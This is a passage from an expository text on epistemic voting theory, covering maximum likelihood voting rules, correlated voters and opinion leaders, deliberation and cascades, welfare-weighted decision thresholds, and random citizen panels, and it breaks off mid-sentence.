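The Borda count gives the right answer here because p is close to one half. Let θ = p/(1 − p). If s judgements agree with a ranking, its probability is proportional to θ^s. When θ is close enough to 1, θ^s is approximately 1 + s · log θ, so the chance that an option is best depends on the average of s over all the rankings that put it first. All of those rankings agree with the judgements that favour the option over another, and the number of those judgements is its Borda score. Each judgement about two other options agrees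 with half of the rankings, so these judgements add the same amount to the average for every option. The option with the highest Borda score is therefore the most likely to be best.

As p rises, the most likely ranking eventually outweighs all the others, and its top option becomes the most likely to be best. In this example, this happens at a p of about 0.515. With a hundred times as many voters in the same proportions, it would happen before p reached 0.5002. The argument for Borda therefore applies when the votes taken together are weak evidence, which is rare in a large electorate unless voters are barely more accurate than a coin flip.

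Condorcet complained that the Borda count used votes about Jack to decide between Peter and Paul. If p is low, those votes are relevant. They are stronger evidence that Paul is better than Jack than that Peter is better than Jack, which makes the rankings with Paul first more probable in total. As Young pointed out in 1988, Condorcet was wrong to think that a candidate who beats every other is always the most likely to be best. But he was probably right that Peter was best, because 70% of the voters' judgements agree with the leading ranking, which suggests that p is far above 0.515.

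His complaint also matters in practice, because somebody can change a Borda result by adding weak options to the ballot. In Young's example with 100 voters, the Borda count ranks three serious options b, a, c. Adding three more options, each of which loses to all the serious ones, changes that ranking to c, a, b. The Kemeny rule ranks them a, b, c both times.

### Best estimate or eventual accuracy

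A voting rule can be a good guide to the truth because it returns the maximum likelihood answer for every possible set of votes, or because it converges, meaning that its chance of being right tends to 1 as voters are added. The plurality theorem establishes convergence. According to *Justifications for Generalizations of Approval Voting* (2023), plurality is also the maximum likelihood estimator if a voter is equally likely to choose each of the wrong options.

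When errors are lopsided, plurality can converge without being the best estimate. Suppose designs A and B are easy to confuse, and residents vote with these probabilities:

| Safest design | Vote for A | Vote for B | Vote for C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| B | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| C | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.40 |

The safest design is always the most likely to receive a resident's vote, so plurality converges to it as the number of voters grows. But when ten residents cast five votes for A, one for B and four for C, plurality selects A, even though these votes would be a third more probable if C were safest than if A were. If A were safest, we would expect B to get more than one vote.

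In *Common Voting Rules as Maximum Likelihood Estimators* (2012, first presented in 2005), Conitzer and Sandholm asked which familiar voting rules are maximum likelihood estimators under at least one noise model. They required votes to be independent given the truth and every voter to have the same probabilities. Without independence, every rule would qualify, because one could choose a noise model that gives probability zero to every set of votes on which the rule would err.

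Their positive result covers every *scoring rule*, which awards fixed points for each place in a voter's ranking, as plurality and Borda do. If each ballot's probability is proportional to 2^s, where s is the number of points it gives to the truly best option, then multiplying over all ballots gives a probability proportional to 2 to the power of that option's total score. The votes are therefore most probable if the best option is the one with the highest score. A similar construction works for finding the whole ranking.

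For the negative results they used a test based on pooling. Suppose a rule gives the same answer for two separate batches of votes. If it is a maximum likelihood estimator, that answer makes each batch most probable. With independent votes, the probability of both batches is the product of the two probabilities, so the same answer must also be best for the combined votes. A rule that changes its answer when the batches are pooled cannot be an estimator of this kind. (The test is useful again for rules that allocate a budget.)

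The single transferable vote fails the test for choosing a winner, because an option can win two batches of ballots separately but lose when they are combined. In the first batch, six ballots rank B > A > C, four rank A > B > C, and three rank C > A > B. C is eliminated first, its three votes pass to A, and A beats B by 7 to 6. The second batch swaps B and C, so A wins again. In the combined vote, B and C have nine first places each and A has only eight, so A is eliminated first.

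| Rule | Maximum likelihood estimator of the winner? | Of the whole ranking? |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring rules, including plurality and Borda | Yes | Yes |
| Single transferable vote | No | Yes |
| Bucklin, Copeland, maximin, ranked pairs | No | No |

The rules in the last row are established methods for ranked ballots. Copeland, for example, scores an option by the number of pairwise contests it wins minus the number it loses.

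A "yes" in this table means only that some noise model fits the rule, and that model may be implausible. Rules marked "no" can still find the truth quickly, so a "no" is not a serious criticism. Caragiannis, Procaccia and Shah (2015) show this in *When Do Noisy Votes Reveal the Truth?* for rules that return the pairwise-majority ranking whenever the majorities form a consistent order, a family that includes the Kemeny rule, Copeland and ranked pairs. Under Mallows' model, every rule in this family converges to the true ranking. The number of voters needed to be right with probability 1 − ε grows only in proportion to log(m/ε), and no rule can improve on that rate.

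The proof applies Hoeffding's inequality to each pair of options and adds up the chances of error. For p = 0.6 and 99% accuracy, the following numbers of voters are enough to recover the full ranking.

| Number of options | Enough voters |
|---|---|
| 2 | 231 |
| 3 | 286 |
| 10 | 421 |
| 20 | 493 |
| 100 | 656 |

Scoring rules can need many more voters for this task. Caragiannis and colleagues prove that a number of voters growing roughly as m² is enough for the Borda count. Plurality needs a number that grows exponentially, because it counts only first places and hardly anyone puts a poor option first. With 20 options and p = 0.6, about one voter in 4,400 puts the second-worst option first. Among a thousand voters, probably none would vote for either of the two worst options, so plurality would have no evidence about their order.

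Approval ballots have the same weakness if everyone must approve the same number of options. Caragiannis and Micha (2017), in *Learning a Ground Truth Ranking Using Noisy Approval Votes*, prove that, whatever that number is, sorting options by approvals takes exponentially many voters to recover the true ranking. Each ballot shows only which options the voter approved, so it gives little information about the order of two options that both rank far too low to be approved.

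These exponential figures apply to recovering the whole order, and finding only the best option is far easier. Under the same model with p = 0.6, about a third of voters put the best option first and about two ninths put the second-best first, whether there are ten options or a hundred. Plurality therefore picks the right winner 99 percent of the time with about 250 voters. Caragiannis and colleagues cite Chierichetti and Kleinberg (2012), who similarly found plurality close to optimal for identifying a single correct option.

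Under Mallows' model, the Kemeny rule is the maximum likelihood estimator, and it needs the fewest voters of any rule to recover the true ranking. But Caragiannis and colleagues construct a noise model in which another rule needs fewer voters than the maximum likelihood estimator. This can happen because they require a rule to be accurate whichever ranking is true, whereas maximum likelihood guarantees only the best average accuracy over all rankings.

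Convergence also requires less knowledge of how voters err. Rules based on pairwise majorities still converge if Mallows' formula is wrong, as long as ballots that rank more pairs wrongly are always less probable. A town seldom knows more than that about its voters' mistakes, so convergence is the more useful guarantee for a large electorate. With a few dozen voters, it guarantees little, and the choice of rule depends on which noise model is most believable.

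## When voters make the same mistakes

The convergence results so far assume that voters err independently, which a secret ballot does not guarantee. Secrecy stops one resident's vote from influencing another's, but two residents who have never met can still make the same mistake for the same reason. Anything that affects two or more votes is a *common cause* of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists shared evidence, such as witness reports; shared influences on how people think, such as a common language or method; and circumstances that affect judgement but have no bearing on the question, such as heat or noise. Residents judging the junction may all have seen the same accident figures, learned to drive under the same rules and attended the same meeting in a stuffy room.

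Common causes usually make errors cluster, and correct judgments too. If one resident is wrong, that is some evidence that the accident figures were misleading, so other people who relied on them are more likely to be wrong too.

### A crowd with one source of evidence

Suppose the choice is again between two designs, and every resident relies on the same council report. The report is sound with probability 0.8, in which case each resident picks the safer design with probability 0.7. Otherwise the report is misleading, and each resident picks the safer design with probability 0.3. Residents interpret the report separately, so their errors are independent given whether the report is sound.

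A single resident is right with probability 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.62. A majority of n residents is right with probability 0.8 × P(n, 0.7) + 0.2 × P(n, 0.3), where P is Condorcet's formula. The table compares this with the accuracy of a majority of n independent voters who are each right with probability 0.62.

| Number of voters | Independent voters | Voters who share the report |
|---|---|---|
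| 1 | 0.620 | 0.620 |
| 3 | 0.677 | 0.670 |
| 11 | 0.796 | 0.753 |
| 21 | 0.871 | 0.784 |
| 101 | 0.993 | 0.800 |
| No limit | 1 | 0.800 |

Adding voters cancels out individual misreadings of the report but can't correct the report itself. When the report is misleading, one reader still has a 30% chance of being right, but a majority of 101 readers has almost none. The crowd can therefore never be right more than 80% of the time, and a hundred voters already come very close to that limit.

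### The effective number of voters

A common way to measure such dependence is the correlation r between one voter's being right and another's. (The link between a voter's signal and a project's quality is a different correlation, which matters for budgets.) Suppose all voters have competence p and every pair has the same r. Each voter's result, 1 for right and 0 for wrong, has variance p(1 − p), and each pair has covariance r · p(1 − p). The variance of the share of correct votes is the sum of n variances and n(n − 1) covariances, divided by n²:

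variance of the share = p(1 − p) · (1 + (n − 1)r) / n.

For m independent voters the variance would be p(1 − p)/m. The two are equal when

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r).

This is the *effective number* of voters. If r is positive, this number cannot exceed 1/r, however many people vote. Cambridge's last budget vote had 10,172 voters. A correlation of 0.001 would leave 911 effective voters, 0.01 would leave 99, and 0.1 would leave 10.

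In the council report example, the covariance arises because each voter's chance of being right is either 0.7 or 0.3, depending on the report. It equals 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.4² = 0.0256. Dividing by 0.62 × 0.38 gives r = 0.109, so however many readers vote, they are equivalent to no more than about nine independent voters.

Negative correlation has the opposite effect, because voters then tend to be wrong on different questions. Suppose three voters are each right two-thirds of the time, and on each question exactly one of them, chosen at random, is wrong. Their majority is always right, whereas the majority of three independent voters with the same competence would be right 74% of the time.

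The effective number measures how much the share of correct votes varies, but accuracy depends on how often that share is above one half. Nine independent voters with p = 0.62 are right 77% of the time, not 80%, and the gap can be much larger. In every row of the next table, a single voter is right 62% of the time and r is 0.109.

| What the voters share | Chance that each voter is right | Accuracy of an unlimited crowd |
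|---|---|---|
| Evidence that is clear with probability 0.28 and otherwise thin | 0.876 if clear, 0.52 if thin | 100% |
| Evidence that is sound with probability 0.8 and otherwise misleading | 0.70 if sound, 0.30 if misleading | 80% |
| An adviser who is right with probability 0.62 and whom each voter follows a third of the time | 0.745 if the adviser is right, 0.416 if wrong | 62% |
| Evidence that is clear with probability 0.40 and otherwise slightly misleading | 0.817 if clear, 0.49 if misleading | 40% |

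In the last row, the crowd does worse than one of its members. Slightly misleading evidence hardly harms an individual, who still has a 49% chance of being right, but the majority of a large enough crowd is almost certain to be wrong. *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (Braha and de Aguiar, 2026) credits Kaniovski (2010) with the general point that knowing voters' competence and pairwise correlation is not enough to determine a majority's accuracy. Kaniovski therefore calculated the best and worst accuracy possible for given values of both.

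A guarantee is still possible if the correlation is low enough. Let V be the variance of the share of correct votes. A standard inequality, the one-sided form of Chebyshev's, says that the probability of error is at most V/(V + (p − ½)²), whatever the pattern of dependence. This is less than a single voter's chance of error, 1 − p, whenever

effective number of voters > (p/(p − ½))².

Ladha published a condition of this kind in 1992, in terms of average competence and average correlation. To meet it, voters with p = 0.6 need an effective number above 36, so in a large crowd their correlation must stay below 0.028. With p = 0.51, the effective number must exceed 2,601 and the limit on correlation is about 0.0004. The voters in the table don't meet the condition, because p = 0.62 requires a correlation below 0.037. A crowd above Ladha's limit may still do well, as the first row shows, but we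 can't tell whether it will from p and r alone.

### Why independence and competence pull apart

Whether voters are independent depends on which facts we hold fixed, and Condorcet's theorem requires them to be both independent and competent given the same facts. In the example of the council report, neither of the following choices meets both requirements. If we hold fixed only which design is safer, each resident has a competence of 0.62, but their errors are correlated. If we also hold fixed whether the report is sound, their errors become independent, but their competence is 0.3 whenever the report is misleading.

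Franz Dietrich and Kai Spiekermann argue in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that this is true of nearly all realistic decisions. To make independence plausible, we must hold fixed as many of the common causes as possible. But fixing more facts narrows the class of cases, and in some narrow classes the evidence is misleading. A juror who is right in most trials may still be wrong in most trials where a lying witness seems honest. Competence is most plausible as an average over a broad class of questions, with few facts fixed. The two assumptions are logically compatible, but reasons to believe one are usually reasons to doubt the other.

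Dietrich and Spiekermann (2010), in *Epistemic democracy with defensible premises*, respond by weakening the competence assumption. They hold fixed enough facts to make votes independent and let competence vary with those facts. They require only that a competence of 0.7 be at least as likely as 0.3, 0.51 at least as likely as 0.49, and so on for every pair of values that sum to 1. They also assume that all voters have the same competence in any given circumstances. Under these assumptions, a larger group is at least as reliable as a smaller one, but reliability normally approaches a limit below 1 as the group grows.

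The proof pairs each favourable circumstance with its mirror image. A majority of voters with competence ½ − e is wrong exactly as often as a majority with competence ½ + e is right. If h(e) is the probability that competence is ½ + e and l(e) the probability that it is ½ − e, the group's accuracy is therefore

½ + Σ (h(e) − l(e)) · (P(n, ½ + e) − ½), summed over all positive e.

By assumption no difference h(e) − l(e) is negative, and by Condorcet's theorem each P(n, ½ + e) grows with n, so the sum cannot fall as n grows. As n tends to infinity, the sum approaches the probability that the circumstances favour the truth plus half the probability that they are neutral. For the council report, this limit is 80%.

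This gives education and discussion a role they lack in the classical theorem, where a large enough crowd is almost certain to be right even if its members are barely better than a coin. What voters learn also matters. If the residents get better at reading sound reports, so that their competence in those cases rises from 0.7 to 0.9, the limit stays at 80%. It rises only if the council issues fewer misleading reports or residents learn to recognize them.

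However, the theorem relies heavily on the assumption about high and low competence, which is not obviously true. Voters with the slightly misleading evidence in the last row of the table violate it, because their competence is often 0.49 and never 0.51, although they are right 62% of the time overall. Voters in a town might be in that position if they judge most questions with a mild shared prejudice and a few with excellent evidence. To apply the theorem, one has to argue that shared evidence helps more often than it misleads, at every level of strength. That is still far more believable than the claim that it never misleads.

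### Correlated crowds that still converge

Pivato (2017), in *Epistemic democracy with correlated voters*, proves that a large crowd can still converge to the right answer when votes are correlated, provided the average covariance between voters shrinks to zero as the crowd grows. Under majority rule with n voters, the variance of the share of correct votes is the average of all n² covariances, counting each voter's own variance. If that average shrinks to zero while average competence stays above one half by a fixed amount, the probability that most votes are correct approaches 1. The theorem also covers plurality, the Borda count, the Kemeny rule and other rules whose result depends on the average ballot.

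The condition allows strong correlation as long as it is local. Suppose each of 10,000 residents has a correlation of 0.3 with 50 neighbours and none with anyone else. The denominator in the formula for the effective number is then 1 + 50 × 0.3 = 16, so the town has 10,000 / 16 = 625 effective voters. A town ten times as large, with equally small neighbourhoods, would have 6,250. Under a single council report, the effective number would be nine in both towns. Pivato shows that social networks meet the condition if they don't become too densely connected as they grow.

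Which result applies depends on whether new voters bring new evidence or only new interpretations of the existing evidence. Residents who have each watched the junction at a different hour resemble the voters in Pivato's model, while people who have all read the same accident report, or jurors who have heard the same witnesses, resemble those in Dietrich and Spiekermann's. Pivato credits Dietrich and List (2004) with showing that a crowd drawing on a few unreliable sources can be no more reliable than those sources taken together.

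Even separate observations may share a hidden flaw. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of doctors who each run their own test for a virus on the same patient. Their results look independent, but something in the patient's physiology could spoil every test. Likewise, residents who watch the junction at different hours may all be watching in an unusually dry summer. For political questions, where much of the evidence is public and limited, it seems safer to assume that a group's accuracy has a ceiling below certainty. Neither theorem determines how high that ceiling is, so it has to be estimated from evidence.

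### Opinion leaders

In 1989, Boland, Proschan and Tong introduced a simple model of a shared influence. An *opinion leader*, who does not vote, forms a view about the right answer. Each voter independently adopts the leader's view with probability π and otherwise follows their own judgement, which is right with probability p.

When the leader is wrong, a voter is right only by not following and then judging correctly, which has probability (1 − π)p. If this exceeds one half, a large crowd overrules the leader's mistakes and converges to the truth. The condition is

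π < 1 − 1/(2p).

For p = 0.6, the threshold is one-sixth. If voters follow the leader more often than that, an infinitely large crowd is right exactly as often as the leader, because it repeats all the leader's errors.

*Bridging Dependence* (Karge, 2026) translates the model into standard measures of dependence. If the leader is right with probability q, any two voters have covariance π²q(1 − q), even if they differ in competence, because the leader affects both only when both follow. When the leader and the voters are all equally competent, the correlation is π², so an influence of one-sixth produces a correlation of only 0.028.

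That is also Ladha's limit for p = 0.6, and the two limits agree for every p. At the threshold, an equally competent opinion leader is the worst case for that amount of correlation, because when the leader errs, with probability 1 − p, the expected share of correct votes is exactly one half. Below the threshold, Ladha's condition guarantees only that the crowd beats one voter. If the dependence comes from such a leader, the crowd's probability of being right also approaches 1 as it grows. This happens even though the correlation doesn't shrink, so Pivato's condition is sufficient but not necessary.

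Karge uses an earlier theorem to apply the translation to approval ballots with several options. If voters left to themselves approve the correct option more often than any other by a margin of at least g, the crowd converges on it as long as π is below g/(1 + g). With approval rates of 0.30 for the correct option and 0.25 for its closest rival, g is 0.05 and the bound is about 0.048, so the guarantee no longer holds if voters follow a leader one time in twenty.

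A leader can do harm even when the correlation between votes is low. If the leader is always wrong, q(1 − q) is zero and the votes are uncorrelated, but the leader lowers everyone's competence from p to (1 − π)p. A good leader can help a small group. Five independent voters with p = 0.6 are right 68% of the time. If each follows, one time in five, a leader who is right 90% of the time, that rises to 77%. The same leader would reduce an unlimited crowd's accuracy from 100% to 90%.

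### Influence through networks

Most influence passes between voters. *Generalizing Condorcet's Jury Theorem to Social Networks* (Braha and de Aguiar, 2025) models a town in which *a* people are permanently committed to the right answer and *b* people to the wrong one. Everyone else is a free voter. At each step, a randomly chosen free voter either keeps their current view or copies somebody picked at random, who may be committed or free. After many steps, the free voters decide by majority.

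A single free voter ends up right with probability a/(a + b). As the town grows, the share of free voters who are right stays random rather than settling at that figure. It follows a beta distribution with parameters a and b, a standard distribution for quantities between 0 and 1. The majority is right with the probability that this distribution assigns to shares above one half.

| Committed to the right and wrong answers | One free voter is right | An unlimited crowd is right |
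|---|---|---|
| 3 and 2 | 60% | 69% |
| 30 and 20 | 60% | 92% |
| 300 and 200 | 60% | above 99.9% |

Braha and de Aguiar prove that when more people are committed to the better option (a) than to the worse one (b), an infinitely large crowd is more likely than a single voter to choose correctly, but it isn't certain to. The correlation between two free voters is 1/(a + b + 1), so with five committed people, a town of any size has the equivalent of at most six independent voters. As the number of committed people on both sides grows, the result approaches Condorcet's theorem.

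Their 2026 paper adds voters who sometimes do the opposite of what they hear, and compares the result with a town where free voters listen only to the committed people and never to one another. When the committed people favour the right answer and copying is more common than contradiction, discussion among free voters always makes the majority less accurate. In an example with 501 free voters, five people are committed to the right answer and two to the wrong one, and voters contradict what they hear 5% of the time. The majority is then right about 64% of the time, by a normal approximation. If the free voters didn't listen to one another, each would be right 69% of the time and the majority almost always.

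If the rate of contradiction stays fixed above zero as the town grows, accuracy falls towards 50%, because free voters hear the committed people less and less often and contradiction scrambles what they hear from one another. This result depends on the number of committed people staying fixed. If their number grew in proportion to the town, the same formulas imply that the correlation would shrink like 1/n and the majority would converge to the truth.

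The shape of the network also affects the majority's accuracy. Braha and de Aguiar simulated 501 free voters with an average of about eight contacts each. Networks in which a few people have far more contacts than most produced higher correlations and less accurate majorities than random networks, apparently because those people acted as secondary opinion leaders. Rings, where people talk only to near neighbours, produced lower correlations and more accurate majorities than random networks. So did rings with a few long-distance links, though the advantage narrowed as the share of such links rose from 1% to 20%. In all four kinds of network, the majority was more accurate than a single voter but less accurate than it would have been without discussion.

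We can learn little from these results about discussions in which people give reasons. The free voters have no evidence of their own and exchange only opinions, so they can add only noise to the committed people's views. The model describes a rumour or a fashion better than it describes a public meeting.

### What deliberation adds and removes

When residents share evidence, what one of them knew becomes a common cause of all their votes. Their judgements become more alike, but each rests on more information. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, discussion should usually make voters more competent, though it can also spread misleading evidence. Groups whose members start with different information have the most to gain, since people who already know the same things have little to tell each other.

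Votes can lose their independence without making the group less accurate. Suppose 101 residents with independent evidence, each right with probability 0.6, truthfully tell one another which way their evidence points. Everyone then votes for the design that most of the evidence supports, so the vote is unanimous and the correlation is 1. The group is still right 98% of the time, the same as if they had voted by secret ballot without talking. If instead only eleven residents share their evidence and everyone else adopts the majority view among those eleven, each resident's competence rises from 0.60 to 0.75, but the group's accuracy falls from 98% to 75% because the votes no longer reflect the other ninety residents' evidence.

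Open voting can lose information in the same way even when everybody reasons well. Braha and de Aguiar describe 1992 work by Bikhchandani and colleagues on *informational cascades*, in which people see what others chose but not why. Suppose the same residents vote one after another by a show of hands. Each weighs the earlier votes together with their own evidence, and follows their own evidence if the two sides balance. Once one design is two votes ahead, no single person's evidence can outweigh that lead, so everyone afterwards votes for the leading design. The first design to get two votes ahead is the safer one with probability 0.36/(0.36 + 0.16), or 69%, and this probability stays the same however many people vote afterwards.

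Voters may also count the same evidence more than once. Braha and de Aguiar report that Dietrich and Spiekermann (2025) found that deliberation can improve a group's judgement, but can also worsen it when people give too much weight to evidence that many of them share. A resident who hears five neighbours praise the roundabout may count five pieces of evidence when all five read the same article. If the neighbours said what they had seen or read, as well as which design they preferred, the resident could recognise that they were relying on the same source.

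## From being right to doing the most good

So far we have treated every wrong decision as equally bad. But a town that builds the second-safest design for its junction loses much less than one that builds a design with more crashes than the old junction. When some mistakes are worse than others, the rule that is right most often may not be the best one.

### Expected welfare

Let the *state*, s, stand for the unknown facts that determine how well each option would turn out, and let V(a, s) be the value of option a in state s. For the junction, V could be the number of injuries that a design prevents over ten years. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this a graded standard of correctness. A voting rule's *expected welfare* is then

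Σ P(s) · P(the rule chooses a, given s) · V(a, s), summed over all options and states.

If V is 1 for the correct option and 0 for the others, this is the probability of being right, as in the earlier theorems.

Suppose the evidence gives a 60% probability that most future accidents will involve turning cars and a 40% probability that most will involve pedestrians. The three designs would prevent the following numbers of injuries.

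| Design | Mostly cars (60%) | Mostly pedestrians (40%) | Expected number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundabout | 30 | 5 | 20 |
| Traffic lights | 10 | 30 | 18 |
| Raised crossing | 25 | 25 | 25 |

A council that wants to be right as often as possible builds the roundabout, which is the best design with probability 0.6. The raised crossing is never the best design, yet it prevents five more injuries on average. Residents asked to vote for the design that is probably the safest would not choose it in a plurality vote, however many took part, because those who expect car accidents would vote for the roundabout and those who expect pedestrian accidents would vote for the lights. To maximise welfare, the council has to ask how likely each kind of accident is, or how good each design would be, and then calculate the expected values.

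### When one mistake is worse than the other

Many votes concern a single proposal, which the group can wrongly adopt or wrongly reject. Suppose a wrong adoption loses nine units of welfare and a wrong rejection loses one. If the proposal is good with probability q, the expected loss is 9(1 − q) from adopting it and q from rejecting it. Adoption is better only when q is above 0.9.

The margin formula gives the lead the proposal needs to meet this threshold. If the prior odds are even, a lead of d votes puts the odds that the proposal is good at (p/(1 − p))^d. These odds must exceed 9, so for p = 0.6, d must be more than 5.4. The margin among 101 voters is always odd, so the proposal must win by at least seven votes, or 54 to 47.

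| Votes needed out of 101 | Adopts a bad proposal | Rejects a good proposal | Right overall | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51 (simple majority) | 2.1% | 2.1% | 97.9% | 0.104 |
| 54 (margin of seven) | 0.4% | 7.5% | 96.0% | 0.057 |
| 68 (two-thirds) | almost never | 92% | 54% | 0.460 |

Requiring 54 votes instead of a simple majority nearly doubles how often the group is wrong, but it nearly halves the expected loss. Requiring two-thirds blocks almost every good proposal. With p = 0.6, a two-thirds rule would be best only if adopting a bad proposal were roughly a million times as bad as rejecting a good one.

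The required margin also depends on how common good proposals are. If only one in four is good, the evidence from the votes must favor the proposal by 27 to 1 instead of 9 to 1, and the required margin rises to nine votes. If rejecting a good proposal is nine times as bad as adopting a bad one, and good and bad proposals are equally common, the group should adopt a proposal that loses 48 to 53. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the best rule for two options can require more or less than a simple majority.

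If p were known to be 0.6, a margin of seven votes would still be enough among 10,001 voters, but a result that close would cast doubt on that value of p. At p = 0.51, the proposal would have to win by 55 votes, which among 101 voters means 78 to 23. Voters with that competence would almost never produce such a margin, even for a good proposal, so in practice the best rule for a group of 101 is to reject every proposal.

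When voters share evidence, even a unanimous vote may not be enough to justify adopting a proposal. Suppose the residents all rely on one council report that has a 0.8 probability of being sound, whether the proposal is good or bad. Their majority is then never more than 80% likely to be right. If wrongly adopting a proposal is nine times as bad for the town as wrongly rejecting one, the town should reject the proposal however large the majority, even though it should follow the majority if its only aim were to be right.

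### Why near-ties matter less

Groups are most likely to choose wrongly between options that are almost equally good, which is also when a wrong choice does the least harm. Let two options differ by g in value, measured on a scale from 0 to 1, and suppose that the better one's approval rate is also higher by g. With n independent voters, Hoeffding's inequality limits the probability of choosing the worse option to exp(−ng²/2). Since that mistake costs g,

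expected loss ≤ g · exp(−ng²/2).

A larger gap raises the first factor and lowers the second. The derivative is exp(−ng²/2) · (1 − ng²), so the bound peaks at g = 1/√n. The expected loss is therefore at most about 0.61/√n, whatever the true gap.

The next table shows how this works for 10,000 voters who each approve exactly one of two options. The second and third columns use a normal approximation.

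| Gap g | Better option wins | Expected loss | Bound on the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 54% | 0.0005 | 0.0010 |
| 0.01 | 84% | 0.0016 | 0.0061 |
| 0.02 | 98% | 0.0005 | 0.0027 |
| 0.05 | above 99.9% | below 0.0001 | below 0.0001 |

A vote that is little better than a coin toss and one that is right 98% of the time have the same expected loss when the stakes are twenty times as high in the second case. If the group is judged only on whether it picks the best option, no number of voters is enough for every possible gap in value between the options, since the gap could always be smaller. If it is judged on welfare, a single electorate size can keep the expected loss below a chosen limit for all gaps. However, the worst expected loss falls slowly as the group grows, and halving it takes four times as many voters.

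More options make little difference to the expected loss. The loss exceeds t only if the best option loses to one that is worse by more than t. With m options, the probability of this is at most (m − 1) · exp(−nt²/2). Integrating over t gives an upper bound on the expected loss that grows only like √(log m / n). With 20 options and 10,000 voters, the bound is about 0.028.

These results assume that approval rates track value. If a gap in value of 0.1 produces a gap in approval of only 0.01, the worst loss is ten times as large for the same number of voters. If the worse option has the higher approval rate, perhaps because it looks good in photographs, the expected loss approaches the full gap in value as the number of voters grows.

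### Voters with different interests

An option may also be good for some residents and bad for others. Suppose a new bus lane would make 60 people better off by 1 unit each and 40 people worse off by 2 units each. If everyone votes for what benefits them, the lane passes 60 to 40 and total welfare falls by 20 units. Each voter has correctly judged how the lane would affect them, so better information about those effects would not change the result.

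A majority may still be able to find what is good for most people when each voter judges whether the proposal is good for them. The correct vote then differs from person to person, and the collectively correct option is the one that is correct for most voters. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits Miller (1986) and List and Spiekermann (2016) with conjecturing theorems of this kind. Under assumptions about competence and independence similar to Condorcet's, a larger electorate is more likely to choose what benefits most of its members, and its reliability may tend to 1.

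The limit is easy to check when everyone has the same competence. Let a share b of the voters benefit, and let each voter judge their own interest correctly with probability p. Votes in favour come from the winners who judge correctly and the losers who don't, so the expected share is

bp + (1 − b)(1 − p) = ½ + 2(b − ½)(p − ½).

If both b and p are above one half, so is this share, and a large electorate adopts the proposal. But when b and p are both about 0.6, only 52% are expected to vote in favour. By a normal approximation, 101 voters then choose what benefits most of them about 67% of the time, and 1,001 voters do so about 90% of the time. When all voters have the same interest and p is 0.6, those figures rise to 98% and above 99.9%.

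Equal competence on both sides is a strong assumption, because people with more at stake have more reason to study a proposal. If the winners from the bus lane judge correctly 60% of the time and the losers 90% of the time, only 40% of votes are expected to be in favour, so a large electorate with these proportions would reject the lane. The rejection is a failure by the standard of what benefits most people, but it raises total welfare.

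Alternatively, voters could judge what is best for everyone. The question of the bus lane would again have a single correct answer, to reject it, and Condorcet's theorem would apply. But voters would need to know how much the lane matters to other people, which is usually harder to judge than their own interest. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it as an open question which way of voting leads a democracy to the common good more easily.

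### When the majority's choice maximises total welfare

*Condorcet meets Bentham* (Pivato 2015) gives a condition under which majority rule and total welfare agree, and the earlier *Statistical utilitarianism* (Pivato 2013) sets out the mathematics. For each voter, subtract the value of option B from the value of option A. Total welfare is higher under A if the mean of these differences is positive, and a majority prefers A if the median is positive. The two standards therefore agree whenever the mean and median have the same sign. For the bus lane compared with doing nothing, the mean is −0.2 and the median is +1, so a majority prefers the bus lane even though it lowers total welfare.

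If the mean and median welfare differences have the same sign for every pair of options, the option with the highest total welfare beats every other in a pairwise majority vote. Majority cycles can't occur, because the majorities follow the order of total welfare. The signs are guaranteed to agree when the mean difference is larger than the standard deviation of the differences, since a mean and a median are never more than one standard deviation apart. Majorities therefore pick the better option when it is far better on average and people's stakes don't vary much.

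Pivato then asks how often the signs would agree in a large population whose members' values come independently from some probability distribution. A normal distribution works as long as no two options have the same average value, because its mean and median coincide. One of his examples has 10,000 voters and seven options. For each pair of options, at most 40% of people in the underlying distribution prefer the one with the lower average value, and the average difference is at least about a third of the standard deviation. The probability that the signs agree for every pair is then at least 97.5%.

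He proves a similar result for *spatial models*, in which political scientists represent policies as points, with coordinates such as the tax rate and spending on schools. Each voter has an ideal point and prefers policies closer to it. If the ideal points are spread symmetrically around a centre, as in a normal distribution, then in a large population the option nearest the centre almost surely wins the pairwise votes and maximises total welfare.

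These examples depend mostly on symmetry, which is doubtful for local public works. Suppose a storm drain is worth 30 units to each of five residents whose homes flood, and costs each of the other 95 one unit in taxes. The drain would raise total welfare by 55 units but lose the vote 95 to 5. Adding voters in the same proportions would only make that result more certain. Whether real distributions of benefits meet the condition is an empirical question, as Pivato says, and the answer could differ from one decision to the next.

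Residents could instead rate the options, so that strong feelings count for more. Pivato (2013) proves that the option with the highest average rating comes close to maximising total welfare in a large population, even if the ratings are very noisy. Each person's rating may contain an error, and people may use the scale differently, so that one person's 5 is another's 8. He assumes the errors are independent and average zero, and the differences in scale are independent random factors that average 1. In his numerical example, 600,000 voters are enough to come within 1.1% of the range of possible values with 99% probability.

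Rescaling everyone's ratings to run from 0 to 1 would stop people from exaggerating, but it can also erase information about how much each person cares. With only two options, every resident gives 1 to the option they prefer and 0 to the other, so the result is the same as a majority vote. Pivato's theorem for rescaled ratings allows people to differ in how much they care, as long as those differences don't systematically favour one side. The bus lane example violates that assumption because the opponents all care twice as much as the supporters.

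His result for approval ballots has the same weakness. He assumes that each voter sorts the options into good and bad, and that one distribution generates the values of good options and another the values of bad ones, regardless of the voter or option. For instance, an option might be worth 3 on average to each voter who approves it and −1 to each voter who doesn't. Each additional approval then raises the option's expected total by 4, so in a large population the option with the most approvals very likely has the highest total welfare or close to it. This fails if voters approve some projects out of mild preference and others because their basements flood.

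### Choosing a budget with a random panel

A town could also leave the decision to a panel of randomly selected residents, as Ireland did when it asked 100 citizens to consider abortion and climate policy between 2016 and 2018. *The Panel Complexity of Sortition* (Brustle, Fioravanti and colleagues, 2025) calculates how large such a panel must be for its budget to give the whole population close to the highest possible welfare.

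In their model, the panel divides a budget among m projects and can fund each one at any level from zero to full. Each resident's dissatisfaction with a budget lies between 0 and 1. More funding never increases it, and a small change in funding changes it only slightly. The panel picks the budget that minimises its own members' average dissatisfaction. To bring the expected average for the whole population within ε of the lowest possible value, it is enough for the number of panel members to be on the order of

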